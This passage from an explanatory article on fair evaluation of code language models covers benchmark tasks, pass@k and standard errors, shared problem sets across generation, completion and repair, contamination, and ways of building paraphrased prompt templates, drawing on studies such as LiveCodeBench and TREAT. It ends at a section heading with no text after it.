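# Comparing code models fairly across coding tasks: shared problem sets, paraphrased prompts and the variance between them

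## What goes into a code model's score

A code model is a language model evaluated on programming tasks, whether or not its developers trained it specifically for code. Researchers and companies compare code models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a method for marking the answers. The marks are usually combined into one percentage per model, which is used to rank the models on a leaderboard.

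A *task* is a kind of programming work with its own input, output and scoring. A *problem* is one item of a benchmark, such as one function to write or one bug to fix. These are the main tasks:

| Task | The model receives | It returns | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | A description in words, often with the function's name and arguments | A program | Run tests on it |
| Completion | The start of a file, up to the middle of a function | The rest of the function | Run tests on it |
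| Repair | Faulty code with an error message or a failing test | Corrected code | Run tests on it |
| Translation | A program in one language | An equivalent program in another | Run tests on it |
| Output prediction | A function and an input | The value the function gives | Run the function and compare |
| Input prediction | A function and an output | Any input that leads to that output | Run the function and compare |
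| Test writing | A function | Tests for it | Share of the function's lines or branches that the tests execute |
| Review | A change to some code | A reviewer's comment | Grade for similarity to a human reviewer's comment |
| Vulnerability detection | A function | "Vulnerable" or "benign" | Compare with an expert's label |

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) builds generation, completion and repair tasks of this kind from a single code repository. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) pairs input prediction with output prediction on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 26 models on seven kinds of work, including translation, test writing, review and vulnerability detection. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted benchmark, tests repair on a much larger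 scale. Solving one of its 500 real GitHub issues means finding and changing the right code in a whole repository. Models usually attempt this inside a scaffold, software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns.

### One problem, from benchmark to leaderboard

An evaluator first chooses which problems to include, and that choice can put the same model's score almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, along with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. One of the problems asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since counting starts at zero. The largest Codex model had a 17% chance of solving this problem in a single attempt, compared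 with 90% for a problem that only asks for each number in a list to go up by one, and 0.5% for one about decoding a scrambled string.

The problem then goes into a *prompt template*, the fixed text that surrounds every problem. Chen and colleagues used little more than the function's first line and its description, and Codex continued the text. Later templates include instructions. In the code generation template for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests, the model is told that it is an expert Python programmer and should return only the program. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, also ran output prediction with two templates. In one, the model was told to answer directly, and in the other to work through the program step by step first. GPT-4o scored 39.1% with the direct template and 91.0% with the step-by-step one, while an older GPT-4 scored 44.3%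 and 64.8%. GPT-4o is five points behind its predecessor or 26 points ahead of it, depending on the template. Because the templates call for different behaviour, the reversal provides little evidence about the effect of wording alone. A *paraphrase*, a rewording that should keep the request exactly the same, is a much smaller change, and one would hope that it matters less.

The model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. *Temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely piece, so its answers hardly vary. At higher temperatures the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. No temperature is standard across studies. Shibaev and colleagues took one answer per problem at temperature 0, Jain and colleagues took ten at 0.2, and Gao and colleagues used 0.8.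 Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score, because the setting can change the score itself. In one of his constructed examples, a model that gets 67% of true-or-false questions right at temperature 1 gets 75% right at temperature 0, because it then always gives the right answer wherever that answer was only the more likely one.

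Models seldom return only code, so scoring requires *answer extraction*, which finds the part of the reply to be scored. Codex tended to keep writing more functions, so Chen and colleagues cut its output at the first sign of one. Chat models surround their code with explanation. Gao and colleagues take the code block if the reply contains exactly one, and otherwise have a second language model look for the intended solution. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply with no extractable code as a failure, just like a wrong program.

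The extracted program then runs against the problem's tests. HumanEval has about eight tests per problem and LiveCodeBench about 17, and a program normally has to pass all of them. More tests catch more wrong programs. Jain and colleagues note that an extended version of HumanEval lowered some scores by up to 8%. The evaluator also sets a time limit. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 7.3% of all attempts failed by exceeding it.

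### From passed tests to a percentage

For most tasks with executable answers, the score is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a single generated answer solves. If the evaluator collects several answers per problem, pass@1 is the share of correct answers on each problem, averaged over the problems. The more general *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. An evaluator could estimate it by generating exactly k answers and looking for a success, but that estimate jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

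pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers to the odd-numbers problem and two are correct. Then pass@1 is 2/10, or 20%. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick five answers and 56 ways to pick five wrong ones, so the result is 1 − 56/252, about 78%. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives only 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

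Pass@1 measures how often a model's single answer is correct, and pass@100 measures how often at least one of a hundred answers is. Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval by the first measure and 70.2% by the second. For a smaller model in the same family, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes answers more varied, which helps only when one correct answer is enough. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in ChatGPT, where repeating a prompt at temperature 0 produced few additional solutions. Two models' pass@k scores are therefore hard to compare unless k and the temperature match.

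A model's average score also depends on how much weight each kind of problem gets. On LiveCodeBench, the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo generated correct programs for 85.3% of the easy problems, 33.0% of the medium ones and 5.1% of the hard ones. Its published total of 41.1% is the plain mean of those three figures. The test period had 125 easy, 136 medium and 88 hard problems, so counting each problem equally would give a total of about 44.7%.

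Whatever the weighting, the average depends on which problems happened to be in the sample. The *standard error* of a proportion measures how far the score would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh set of equally many problems from the same source. For a score p on N problems, with one answer each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N).

A model that solves 60% of 200 problems has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 53% to 67%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems, so the same score on 800 problems would have a standard error of 1.7 points. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on an open code model, estimates the noise from the choice of CRUXEval's 800 problems at about 1.5%. The sample size is the number of problems, even when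 the model answers each one several times. Treating five answers to each of 200 problems as 1,000 separate problems would make the interval too narrow for any claim about new problems.

A leaderboard ranks models by their average scores, so neighbouring models get different ranks even when their averages are very close. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode. In 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, the two models' scores could not be told apart at the 95% level.

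### Three questions that look alike

People read a table of models and tasks as an answer to at least three questions, and the questions need different evidence.

**Is model A better than model B on one task?** This is the easiest question to answer because both models can be tested on the same problems, with the same template and tests, so a hard problem or a strict time limit affects both. Noise remains, but a paired comparison, which measures the difference between the models on each problem, removes much of it.

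To check whether the order of the models holds on another task, an evaluator needs a trustworthy order within each task and a measure of rank agreement, meaning how similar the two orders are. The scores don't need to share a scale. On LiveCodeBench the orders are mostly alike, and scores correlate at 0.98 between generation and repair and at 0.89 between generation and output prediction. Among the exceptions, Claude 3 Opus trailed the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo on generation, 32.8% to 36.3%, but led it 58.7% to 55.7% at predicting the correct output from a problem's description alone. This reversal may not reflect a difference in skill, because the three-point lead on prediction is not much larger than the standard error of either model's score, which is at least 2.4 points. The problems also differed, since the full generation task has 511 problems, while the prediction task has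 442 items taken from 181 problems on a single site.

Training experiments give stronger evidence that a model can improve on one coding task without improving on another, because the model stays nearly the same. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Meta researchers added step-by-step records of running Python programs to a small model's training. Output prediction on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, the score on SWE-bench Verified was 18.4% with the records and 18.6% without them.

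**Is one model better at task X than at task Y?** This is the hardest of the three questions to answer because it requires comparing scores on different scales. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 89.9% on code generation, 67.3% on vulnerability detection and 26.9% on review, and they conclude that it performs poorly on review. That may be true, but these scores are not enough to establish it. The review score is a grade from 1 to 5 multiplied by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20%, and the grade measures similarity to what one human reviewer wrote. All 26 models scored between 26.9% and 31.7% on review. Vulnerability detection is a yes-or-no question on a nearly balanced set, so random guessing would score about 50%, whereas randomly guessing a whole program would score close to 0%.

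Subtracting the guessing level from each score does not make scores comparable across tasks, since the tasks can still differ in what counts as success. LiveCodeBench's repair score includes the problems a model had already solved at the first attempt. The November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo scored 36.3% on generation and 42.6% on repair, so it fixed about a tenth of its failed programs. A task's difficulty is just as arbitrary. *CodeWalk* (2026) builds hard problems by combining easier ones. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired every bug when each came alone, but solved 78.6% of the problems when the same bugs came several at a time. Whether the model appears better at repair than at a task on which it scores 85% therefore depends on how many bugs the benchmark's builders put into each problem.

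Comparing the model with other models is safer. GPT-5 ranked first of 26 on generation and last of 26 on review, and stretching either scale would not change those ranks. They might change if it were compared with different models or, because all the scores were within five points of each other, tested on different problems.

### What most published comparisons leave mixed together

Most published comparisons change the problems whenever they change the task, and they try only one wording of each prompt. Of the eight benchmarks that Gao and colleagues compare, only their own uses more than one prompt per task, and even there the generation problems come from programming-practice sites, the review problems from GitHub and the vulnerable functions from a separate security dataset. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*,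 surveyed 672 code benchmarks and found that about two thirds of the evaluations were run only once, that 38% of the benchmarks did not publish their prompts, and that only half reported settings such as temperature. Of 30 representative benchmarks they examined closely, 77% had no check on whether the prompt was a good one. If a model places second on generation and sixth on repair in such a comparison, the drop may come from the model's abilities, the change of problems or prompt wording that suited its rivals better, and readers cannot tell which from the published scores.

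## Using one set of problems for several coding tasks

A shared problem set is one sample of problems that an evaluator uses to build the items for several tasks. Because the tasks share the same problems, differences between problems cannot explain why a model ranks higher on one task than on another. Each problem needs a description in words, a verified solution, and tests that the solution passes.

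The HumanEval problem of summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list can supply six tasks. The broken version in the table does not check whether a number is odd.

| Task | The model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The description | A Python function that passes the tests |
| Translation | The verified Python function | A Java function that passes the same tests |
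| Repair | The broken version and a failing test | A function that passes the tests |
| Output prediction | The verified function and the list 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 |
| Input prediction | The verified function and the result 12 | Any list for which the function returns 12 |
| Test writing | The verified function | Tests that accept it and reject the broken version |

An evaluator has to run every broken version and confirm that it fails at least one test. Otherwise a model could pass the repair task by returning the code unchanged. On the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for example, the broken function still returns the correct answer, 12, because both numbers at even positions are odd. The list 3, 3, 4, 4 exposes the mistake, because the correct answer is 3 and the broken function returns 7. The broken version is also useful for scoring the tests that models write. A test on 5, 8, 7, 1 alone can reach full line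 coverage without detecting the missing check.

### What stays the same across tasks

Sharing problems across tasks keeps the domain the same, so one task doesn't use contest puzzles while another uses web-server code. It also keeps the selection the same, so if the sample happens to contain many string-handling problems, every task includes them. Each problem has one release date, so if a model could have seen it in training, that is true for every task.

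A shared problem set lets evaluators compare the gap between two models across tasks. If model A leads model B by ten points on generation but trails by ten on repair, the change of task is a much better explanation than it would be if the scores came from two unrelated benchmarks. A shared set still can't show that a model is better at repair than at generation, because the scoring differs and the evaluator decides which bug to insert or how much of a function to leave out.

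One task's prompt can also reveal the answer to another. The translation prompt in the table contains a complete solution to the generation problem, and the repair prompt contains most of one. This is harmless if the model gets each item in a fresh conversation, with no memory or files carried over, and any worked examples come from outside the problem set.

Descriptions can also give away the solution. For their tasks built from Django, a widely used Python web framework, Shibaev and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 write a standard docstring, a short description placed inside the code, for every method (a function that belongs to a class). One of their example methods consists of a single line that returns `remote_field`. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the docstring that the method returns `remote_field`, so a model that receives this docstring has little left to work out.

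### How much published benchmarks really share

Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench's four tasks, which they call scenarios, from 511 problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The scenarios are generating code, repairing code, predicting a program's output from its code, and predicting the correct output from the problem's description alone. Only generation and repair use all 511 problems. For predicting output from code, they gathered about 2,000 correct human submissions to LeetCode problems, removed programs that were too long or did heavy arithmetic, and kept at most six per problem. That left 479 items from 85 problems.

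Across models, the scores on every pair of scenarios correlate at more than 0.88, and those on the two kinds of output prediction correlate at 0.96. These correlations are high partly because the models range from one with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, so the weak models will score below the strong ones on almost any task, even if models of similar ability change places. Generation and repair correlate at 0.98, partly because the repair score includes problems solved on the first attempt.

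Despite the high correlation, models with similar generation scores can differ at repair. GPT-4's June 2023 version and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.9% and 33.0% on generation, but 35.6% and 40.7% after the repair step, which means that GPT-4 fixed about 3% of its failures and Gemini about 11%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because each model repaired its own failed programs and so had different bugs to fix. The repair prompt also includes the problem's description, so a model can ignore the broken code and solve the problem from scratch. To separate repair from a lucky second try, an evaluator should also give each model a second attempt without showing it the broken program.

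The TREAT benchmark looks more unified than it is. Its seven kinds of work draw on these sources:

| Task in TREAT | Source of the problems |
|---|---|
| Generation | The programming-practice sites HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks |
| Translation | HackerRank, plus PolyHumanEval, a version of HumanEval in 14 languages |
| Input and output prediction | 200 problems from the HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks pool |
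| Summarisation | 200 functions with docstrings from GitHub |
| Review | 200 code changes per programming language from GitHub |
| Test writing | 200 functions from a collection of 24 Python projects |
| Vulnerability detection | PrimeVul, a security dataset |

Only the first three rows have problems in common, and the third may use a different sample from the same pool. Gao and colleagues are inconsistent about where the translation problems came from. Their main text names GeeksforGeeks, but their description of the experiment says that translation reused the HackerRank sample from generation. They probably used HackerRank, since the results have a column for it and none for GeeksforGeeks. The overall scores also mix the sources in different proportions. Judging by the averages, HackerRank makes up about a quarter of the generation score and more than half of the translation score, so comparing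 the separate HackerRank scores is fairer.

Those separate scores allow a useful check on how much the choice of problems matters. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the scores that Gao and colleagues report for 26 models, the rank correlations are:

| Comparison | Task | Problems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
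| Generation and translation, both on HackerRank | Changes | Same | 0.86 |
| Generation on HackerRank and on GeeksforGeeks | Same | Change | 0.77 |
| Translation on HackerRank and on PolyHumanEval | Same | Change | 0.77 |
| Generation on GeeksforGeeks, translation on HackerRank | Changes | Change | 0.64 |

Changing the problems changed the ranking at least as much as changing the task did. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, came third at generation on HackerRank and twentieth on GeeksforGeeks. With only 26 models, the difference between 0.77 and 0.86 could be due to chance, and 20 of the models are within eight points of each other on PolyHumanEval, so their order there is not very reliable. But most published comparisons work like the last row, and a reader who saw only that row would attribute all of the disagreement to the task.

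Two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, show the same thing on a smaller scale. On HackerRank they were almost level at generation (58.8% and 57.0%) but far apart at translation (79.7% and 58.4%). Even if the sample had only 100 problems, the translation gap would be more than three standard errors. On PolyHumanEval, however, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was slightly ahead at translation, 95.1% to 93.9%. PolyHumanEval may be too easy to separate them, or something about HackerRank, such as the site's rules for reading input and printing output, may make Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fail problems it could otherwise solve. On HackerRank, its translation score was barely higher than its generation score even though the translation prompt contained a correct program.

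### The same models on the same Django methods

The Django study comes closest to a fully shared set. Shibaev and colleagues took the April 2022 version of Django and tied each method to the tests that check it. They replaced the method's body with a line that returns nothing, ran Django's whole test suite, and recorded which tests now failed. If none failed, they dropped the method, since they could not have told a right answer from a wrong one. They used 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing, and kept related classes on the same side of the split so that a model could not train on a close relative of a test item.

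Each of the 359 methods was then used to make three items. For generation, the model receives the method's name and arguments, its docstring, and the rest of the file. For completion, it receives the file up to about the middle of the method, without the new docstring, and has to write the rest. For repair, it receives the whole file with one broken method and the error output from the tests, and has to find the faulty method and rewrite it. The same tests check all three answers.

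The two Qwen models scored as follows. The standard error of each gap is the square root of the sum of the two models' sampling variances, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N), with N = 359.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 67.4% | 64.1% | +3.3 | 3.5 |
| Completion | 43.5% | 60.2% | −16.7 | 3.7 |
| Repair | 46.8% | 47.4% | −0.6 | 3.7 |

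Only the completion gap is clear, at about four and a half standard errors from zero. The other two gaps are within one. This formula treats the two models' results as independent, and a paired comparison would probably be more precise. However, the 359 methods come from only 184 families of related classes, and methods in one family may succeed or fail together. Even if each family counted as a single observation, the completion gap would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

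The difference between the gaps needs its own test, because one gap can be clear and another unclear even if the two don't really differ. The completion and repair gaps differ by 16.1 points. If the noise in the two gaps is independent, the standard error of that difference is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.2 points, so the difference is about three standard errors. The completion and generation gaps differ by even more, 20 points. With separate benchmarks, the completion problems might have suited Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Here all three tasks use the same methods, so a different choice of problems can't explain why its lead is missing from the other two tasks.

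The scores don't show why completion makes the difference. Qwen3-32B may be worse at inferring a method's purpose from half of its code. It may also be worse at returning a bare, correctly indented fragment that starts mid-method, which only the completion prompt requires.

To get plausible bugs for the repair task, Shibaev and colleagues collected 89 wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, then 83 from a smaller Qwen3 model and 126 from a very small one, and scrambled the code of the 61 methods that all three had solved. Every model received the same broken methods, which is an improvement on LiveCodeBench. But a quarter of these methods are Qwen3-32B's own failed attempts, which may have lowered its repair score. Scoring the other 270 items separately would show whether it did.

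Stronger models also perform unevenly across tasks. On the same methods, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close on generation (84.7% and 86.4%) and completion (78.0% and 78.3%), but GPT-5 led by 79.7% to 61.0% on repair, a gap of more than five standard errors. The study's text places GPT-5's advantage in completion, which doesn't match its table of scores. Of the 28 possible pairs among eight commercial models from 2025, 20 kept the same order between generation and completion, and 17 between generation and repair. Chance alone would give 14 on average. Many of the reversals involve models within a few points of each other.

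Shibaev and colleagues built the suite to find out whether training for SWE-bench makes a model better at coding in general. They tested seven publicly released checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved after further training, in this case on records of agents resolving GitHub issues. The checkpoints scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they started from. Django supplies 46% of that benchmark, so Django methods were where the skill was most likely to carry over. Yet scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons with the starting models across the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, and rose in the other ten. Six of the seven checkpoints improved on generation, but six declined on completion and six on repair, the task most like resolving an issue.

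The paper warns against reading much into small changes, because each score comes from a single run at temperature 0. By the rough standard used above, seven of the 18 declines are larger than sampling noise would explain, and none of the ten gains are. Four of those seven declines come from one small checkpoint, SWE-agent-LM-7B, which often replied in an agent's format, so the scoring program could not run its code. The suite also ran without the scaffold these checkpoints were trained to use. The results are therefore good evidence that large gains on SWE-bench did not carry over to single-turn tasks on similar code, but weaker evidence that the training made the models worse at those tasks.

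A second experiment trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on one Django task at a time, using the methods set aside for training. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. After training on completion, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 14.5 points on that task and lost 22.8 on repair. A tendency to reply in the completion format may explain part of that loss, but unfamiliar code can't, since both scores come from the same 359 methods.

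### Whether a hard problem stays hard

Models can keep the same ranking across tasks even if the problems they find hard change. In *CoCoNUT*, Beger and Dutta (2025) tested whether the same problems stay hard. They gave models the reference solutions to 161 HumanEval problems and asked for the exact sequence of line numbers that Python would execute on a given input. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, they then ranked the problems twice, by how many tests its own generated solution failed and by how closely its traces matched the real ones. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, depending on the prompt and the set of tests.

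The model failed to solve 17% to 20% of the problems that it failed to trace. It failed to solve about 20% of all the problems, so this is roughly the overlap one would expect if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Tracing was hard mostly because of the length of the execution, and a simple loop is easy to write but tedious to follow when it runs many times.

This is thin evidence for a general rule. It comes from one model, released in 2024, which solved about 80% of the problems. Most problems therefore tie for easiest at generation, which makes a correlation harder to detect. This problem is worse with newer models. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 and o4-mini answered about 98% of input and output prediction items correctly, which leaves too few failures to compare with failures at generation. Repeating the experiment on current models would require longer programs. Repair and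 translation would also be worth including, because their difficulty may follow that of generation more closely than the difficulty of tracing does.

If the result does hold more widely, sharing problems between tasks has a limited benefit. A shared set still removes the bias of choosing different kinds of problems for different tasks. But it makes the comparison between tasks less noisy only when difficulty on those tasks is related, because a sample that happens to be hard then lowers both scores and some of the noise cancels. If difficulty is unrelated, the comparison is as noisy as it would be with two separate samples of the same size.

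### When the one pool is a bad one

The most obvious drawback of relying on a single pool of problems is limited coverage. Contest problems involve no large codebase, and Django is one Python project with its own conventions. Some kinds of work don't fit into a shared set at all, because a contest problem has no reviewer's comments and seldom contains a security flaw. In their sketch of a broad evaluation, Shibaev and colleagues proposed taking code review tasks from merged changes with human comments, and security repair tasks from published vulnerability reports.

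Requiring every problem to suit every task narrows the pool further. LiveCodeBench could have used one sample for all its scenarios by keeping only the 85 problems suitable for predicting output from code, but that sample would have favoured problems with short, simple solutions and raised the standard error of a 50% score from 2.2 points to 5.4. A reasonable compromise is to use all the suitable problems for each task and also report scores on the common subset.

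Contamination, where a model has trained on the problems used to test it, also affects every task at once. Jain and colleagues could detect it because their problems are dated. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month after its estimated training cutoff. The version trained to follow instructions dropped at the same point in generation, repair and both kinds of output prediction. Performance on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level over the same months. A reader who looked only at the older LeetCode problems would have seen strong results on all four tasks, all inflated by the same contamination.

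Similarly, a faulty test that rejects a correct program does so in generation, translation and repair alike, so the errors don't average out across tasks. Gao and colleagues caught some faulty tests early by running extra tests against the reference Java programs and discarding those with mismatched types or numbers too large for Java. Tests can also be too weak. For example, a Django test that fails when a method returns nothing may still pass when the method is subtly wrong.

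The best defence against contamination is to use only problems released after the latest training cutoff among the models being compared, and to apply that date to all tasks. This reduces the sample size. For LiveCodeBench, a cutoff of September 2023 left 349 problems for generation and repair, 254 items for prediction from descriptions and 188 for prediction from code. The protection is also temporary, and all the problems in that 2024 version are older than the models now in use. The Django suite never had this protection, because its code has been public since at least April 2022. Memorised code would probably help most with completion, where the prompt quotes the first half of the original method.

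A second, independent pool of problems guards against more kinds of failure, because a leak, a bad set of tests or a peculiar domain is unlikely to affect two unrelated sources in the same way. LiveCodeBench used AtCoder as a second pool alongside LeetCode, and TREAT used PolyHumanEval alongside HackerRank. In TREAT, Qwen3-32B had a large lead at translation on HackerRank but not on PolyHumanEval. The second pool can be smaller than the first and doesn't have to support every task, but it should include the tasks on which the main conclusion depends.

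### The same problems in several programming languages

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between programming languages. Gao and colleagues used the same generation problems for Python and Java. GPT-5 scored 89.1% in Python and 90.8% in Java, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.3% and 55.2%. Because the problems were the same, their difficulty can't explain DeepSeek-V3's lower score in Java. The prompt may explain some of the gap, since one wording asked for a "Java script" and several models answered in JavaScript.

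Verified solutions are harder to find in some languages than in others. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) uses 961 contest problems with accepted solutions in at least seven of 11 languages to study how models represent code internally. Of these problems, 959 had Python solutions and only 369 had Ruby solutions. Average solution length also ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Tasks that put a solution in the prompt, such as translation and repair, therefore give the model about six times as much code to read in Rust as in Python for the same problem.

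### Building a shared set

The following procedure suits an evaluator who wants to compare several models on several tasks.

1. List the tasks and choose a source whose problems can support most of them. Test any task that doesn't fit, such as review, separately, and label it as coming from different data.
2. Find the latest training cutoff among the models and collect only problems published after it. Record each problem's date, so that later users can apply a later cutoff.
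3. Run the verified solution against the tests, then run an empty version and a few wrong ones. Drop the problem or mend its tests if the correct solution fails or a wrong one passes.
4. Draw the sample before building any items. About 800 problems keep the standard error of an unpaired gap between two models at or below 2.5 points, and 359 problems keep it at or below 3.7.
5. Build the items for each task from that sample. Give every model the same broken programs, and take the bugs from people or from models outside the comparison. If that isn't possible, record which model produced each bug and report the scores without that model's own mistakes.
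6. Read a few dozen prompts for each task and look for descriptions that give away the code. Send each item in a fresh conversation, and take any worked examples from elsewhere.
7. Keep one identifier for each problem through all its items. Six programs from one problem are still one problem when it comes to calculating the standard error.
8. Report the gap between models on each task twice, once on all the problems that suit the task and once on the problems that all the tasks share.
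9. Repeat the most important comparison on a second pool from an unrelated source. If a gap appears in only one of the pools, report it as a result about that pool.

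## Writing prompts that differ in wording but ask for the same thing

The prompt for each task built from a shared problem set can be worded in many ways. To measure how much the wording matters, an evaluator needs several prompts for each task that ask for exactly the same thing. Two prompts do this if they give the model the same information and the same answers are correct for both. If one prompt leaves out a requirement or gives away part of the solution, it sets a different task, and a change in the models' ranking may have nothing to do with wording.

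### Rewording the template or the problem

A prompt consists of a template and a problem, and an evaluator can reword either. Studies of prompt wording also use changes that aren't paraphrases, such as deleting a requirement or adding typing errors. The examples below use a HumanEval problem in which the model must write a function that inserts a given number between each pair of neighbouring elements in a list.

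| Change | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the template | For every problem, "Write a Python function that does the following" becomes "Implement the Python function described below" | Would the ranking hold if another evaluator had written the instructions? |
| Reword each description | "Between every two neighbouring elements" becomes "between each pair of adjacent elements" | Do models depend on the exact published text of a problem? |
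| Remove information | The description only says to insert the number into the list | How well do models guess what an incomplete request means? |
| Add noise | The text has a misspelt name and a missing colon | How well do models cope with careless typing? |

Rewording the template is the most useful change for comparing tasks because every task has a template, while many, such as translation and output prediction, have no description to reword.

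The two kinds of rewording also affect scores differently. An awkward phrase in a template affects every problem, so adding more problems won't remove the effect. If an evaluator rewords 200 descriptions separately, the changes will raise scores on some problems and lower them on others, and much of the effect will cancel out in the average.

Rewording descriptions is still a good way to look for memorised problems. If a model solves many published problems but fails faithful paraphrases of them, it may have memorised the originals from its training data.

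### Asking a model for two paraphrases

For six of the seven kinds of work in the TREAT benchmark, Gao and colleagues started from one published template each. The template for input and output prediction came from CRUXEval, for example, and the one for vulnerability detection from the study that introduced the PrimeVul dataset. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write two paraphrases of each template and checked their validity by hand. Each model answered every item in all three wordings, and its score is the average across them.

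Some instructions were outside these templates, in the system prompt, which is a separate message with general rules that comes before the user's request. For summarisation, review, and input and output prediction, the system prompt required answers in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read. Keeping this requirement in a separate message is sensible because paraphrasing the template then can't change it by accident.

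For code generation, Gao and colleagues used three templates, one each from BigCodeBench, OctoPack and LiveCodeBench. Switching between them is a larger change than paraphrasing, because templates by different teams can differ in the role assigned to the model, the kind of program requested and the amount of explanation allowed. If scores vary more between prompts on generation than on translation, the reason may be that the generation prompts were less alike. An evaluator who wants to compare how sensitive tasks are to wording should produce the paraphrases in the same way for each task.

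### Changing a template piece by piece

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, made smaller and more controlled changes. They aimed for 100 versions of the prompt template for each of eight tasks, which covered input and output prediction, test writing and defect detection. They left out HumanEval because its prompts are too simple to vary much.

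They first split each template by hand into four kinds of parts, which they call nodes:

- **Text nodes** contain instructions and code.
- **Tag nodes** contain the names of sections, such as "ANS" for the answer.
- **Format nodes** contain the marks around those names, such as square brackets.
- **Delimiter nodes** contain whatever separates the sections, such as a line break.

Five operations can change the prompt: rewording a text, rewording a tag, changing a tag's capitalization, changing the format marks and changing the delimiter. None of them adds or removes a node, so the prompt keeps the same sections in the same order.

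One of their examples applies all five operations to a shortened template for output prediction. With a small function filled in, the template looks like this:

```
You are given a Python function ...
[PY]
def f(n):
    return n + 1
assert f(3) == ??
[/PY]
[ANS]
assert f(3) == 4
[/ANS]
```

The operations change it as follows:

| Step | Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reword the text | "You are given" | "You will be given" |
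| 2 | Reword the tag | `ANS` | `Result` |
| 3 | Change the capitals | `Result` | `RESULT` |
| 4 | Change the format | Square brackets, with a closing tag | `###` before the tag, with no closing tag |
| 5 | Change the delimiter | A line break | A line break and three backticks |

The result is:

````
You will be given a Python function ...
### PY
```
def f(n):
    return n + 1
assert f(3) == ??
```
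### RESULT
```
assert f(3) == 4
```
````

Step 4 changes both headings because all sections share one format node.

A change to one node can make another node wrong. For example, instructions that tell the model to put its answer in `[ANS]` tags are wrong once the tag changes to `[RESULT]`. Pan and colleagues therefore wrote rules for each template that list which nodes refer to which. When a change breaks such a reference, GPT-4o receives the inconsistent text and an explanation of the problem, and rewrites the text to fix it. In this example, it would rewrite the instructions to mention the `[RESULT]` tags.

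The procedure is a loop that starts with a pool containing only the original template. In each round, the program picks a template and an operation at random, and GPT-4o supplies the new wording. The program applies the change, repairs any broken references and runs its checks. A template that passes goes into the pool, where later rounds can change it again. The loop ends when the pool holds 100 templates, which are on average about four or five operations away from the original.

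The main check on meaning uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program applies this check only to text nodes of more than ten words, and rejects a change if the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is below 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Pan and colleagues then compared all the reworded texts and tags with the originals by hand, and kept every template.

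The structure stays fixed, but many of the changes affect typography more than wording. One template puts the marks "¿¡!" before each tag and "¡¿?" after it. Another relabels two answer options from "A" and "B" to "Alpha" and "Beta", so the scoring program has to accept different answers. The spread in scores therefore combines the effects of wording, layout and labels. An evaluator interested only in wording could run the same loop with the text operation alone.

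### How a paraphrase changes the request

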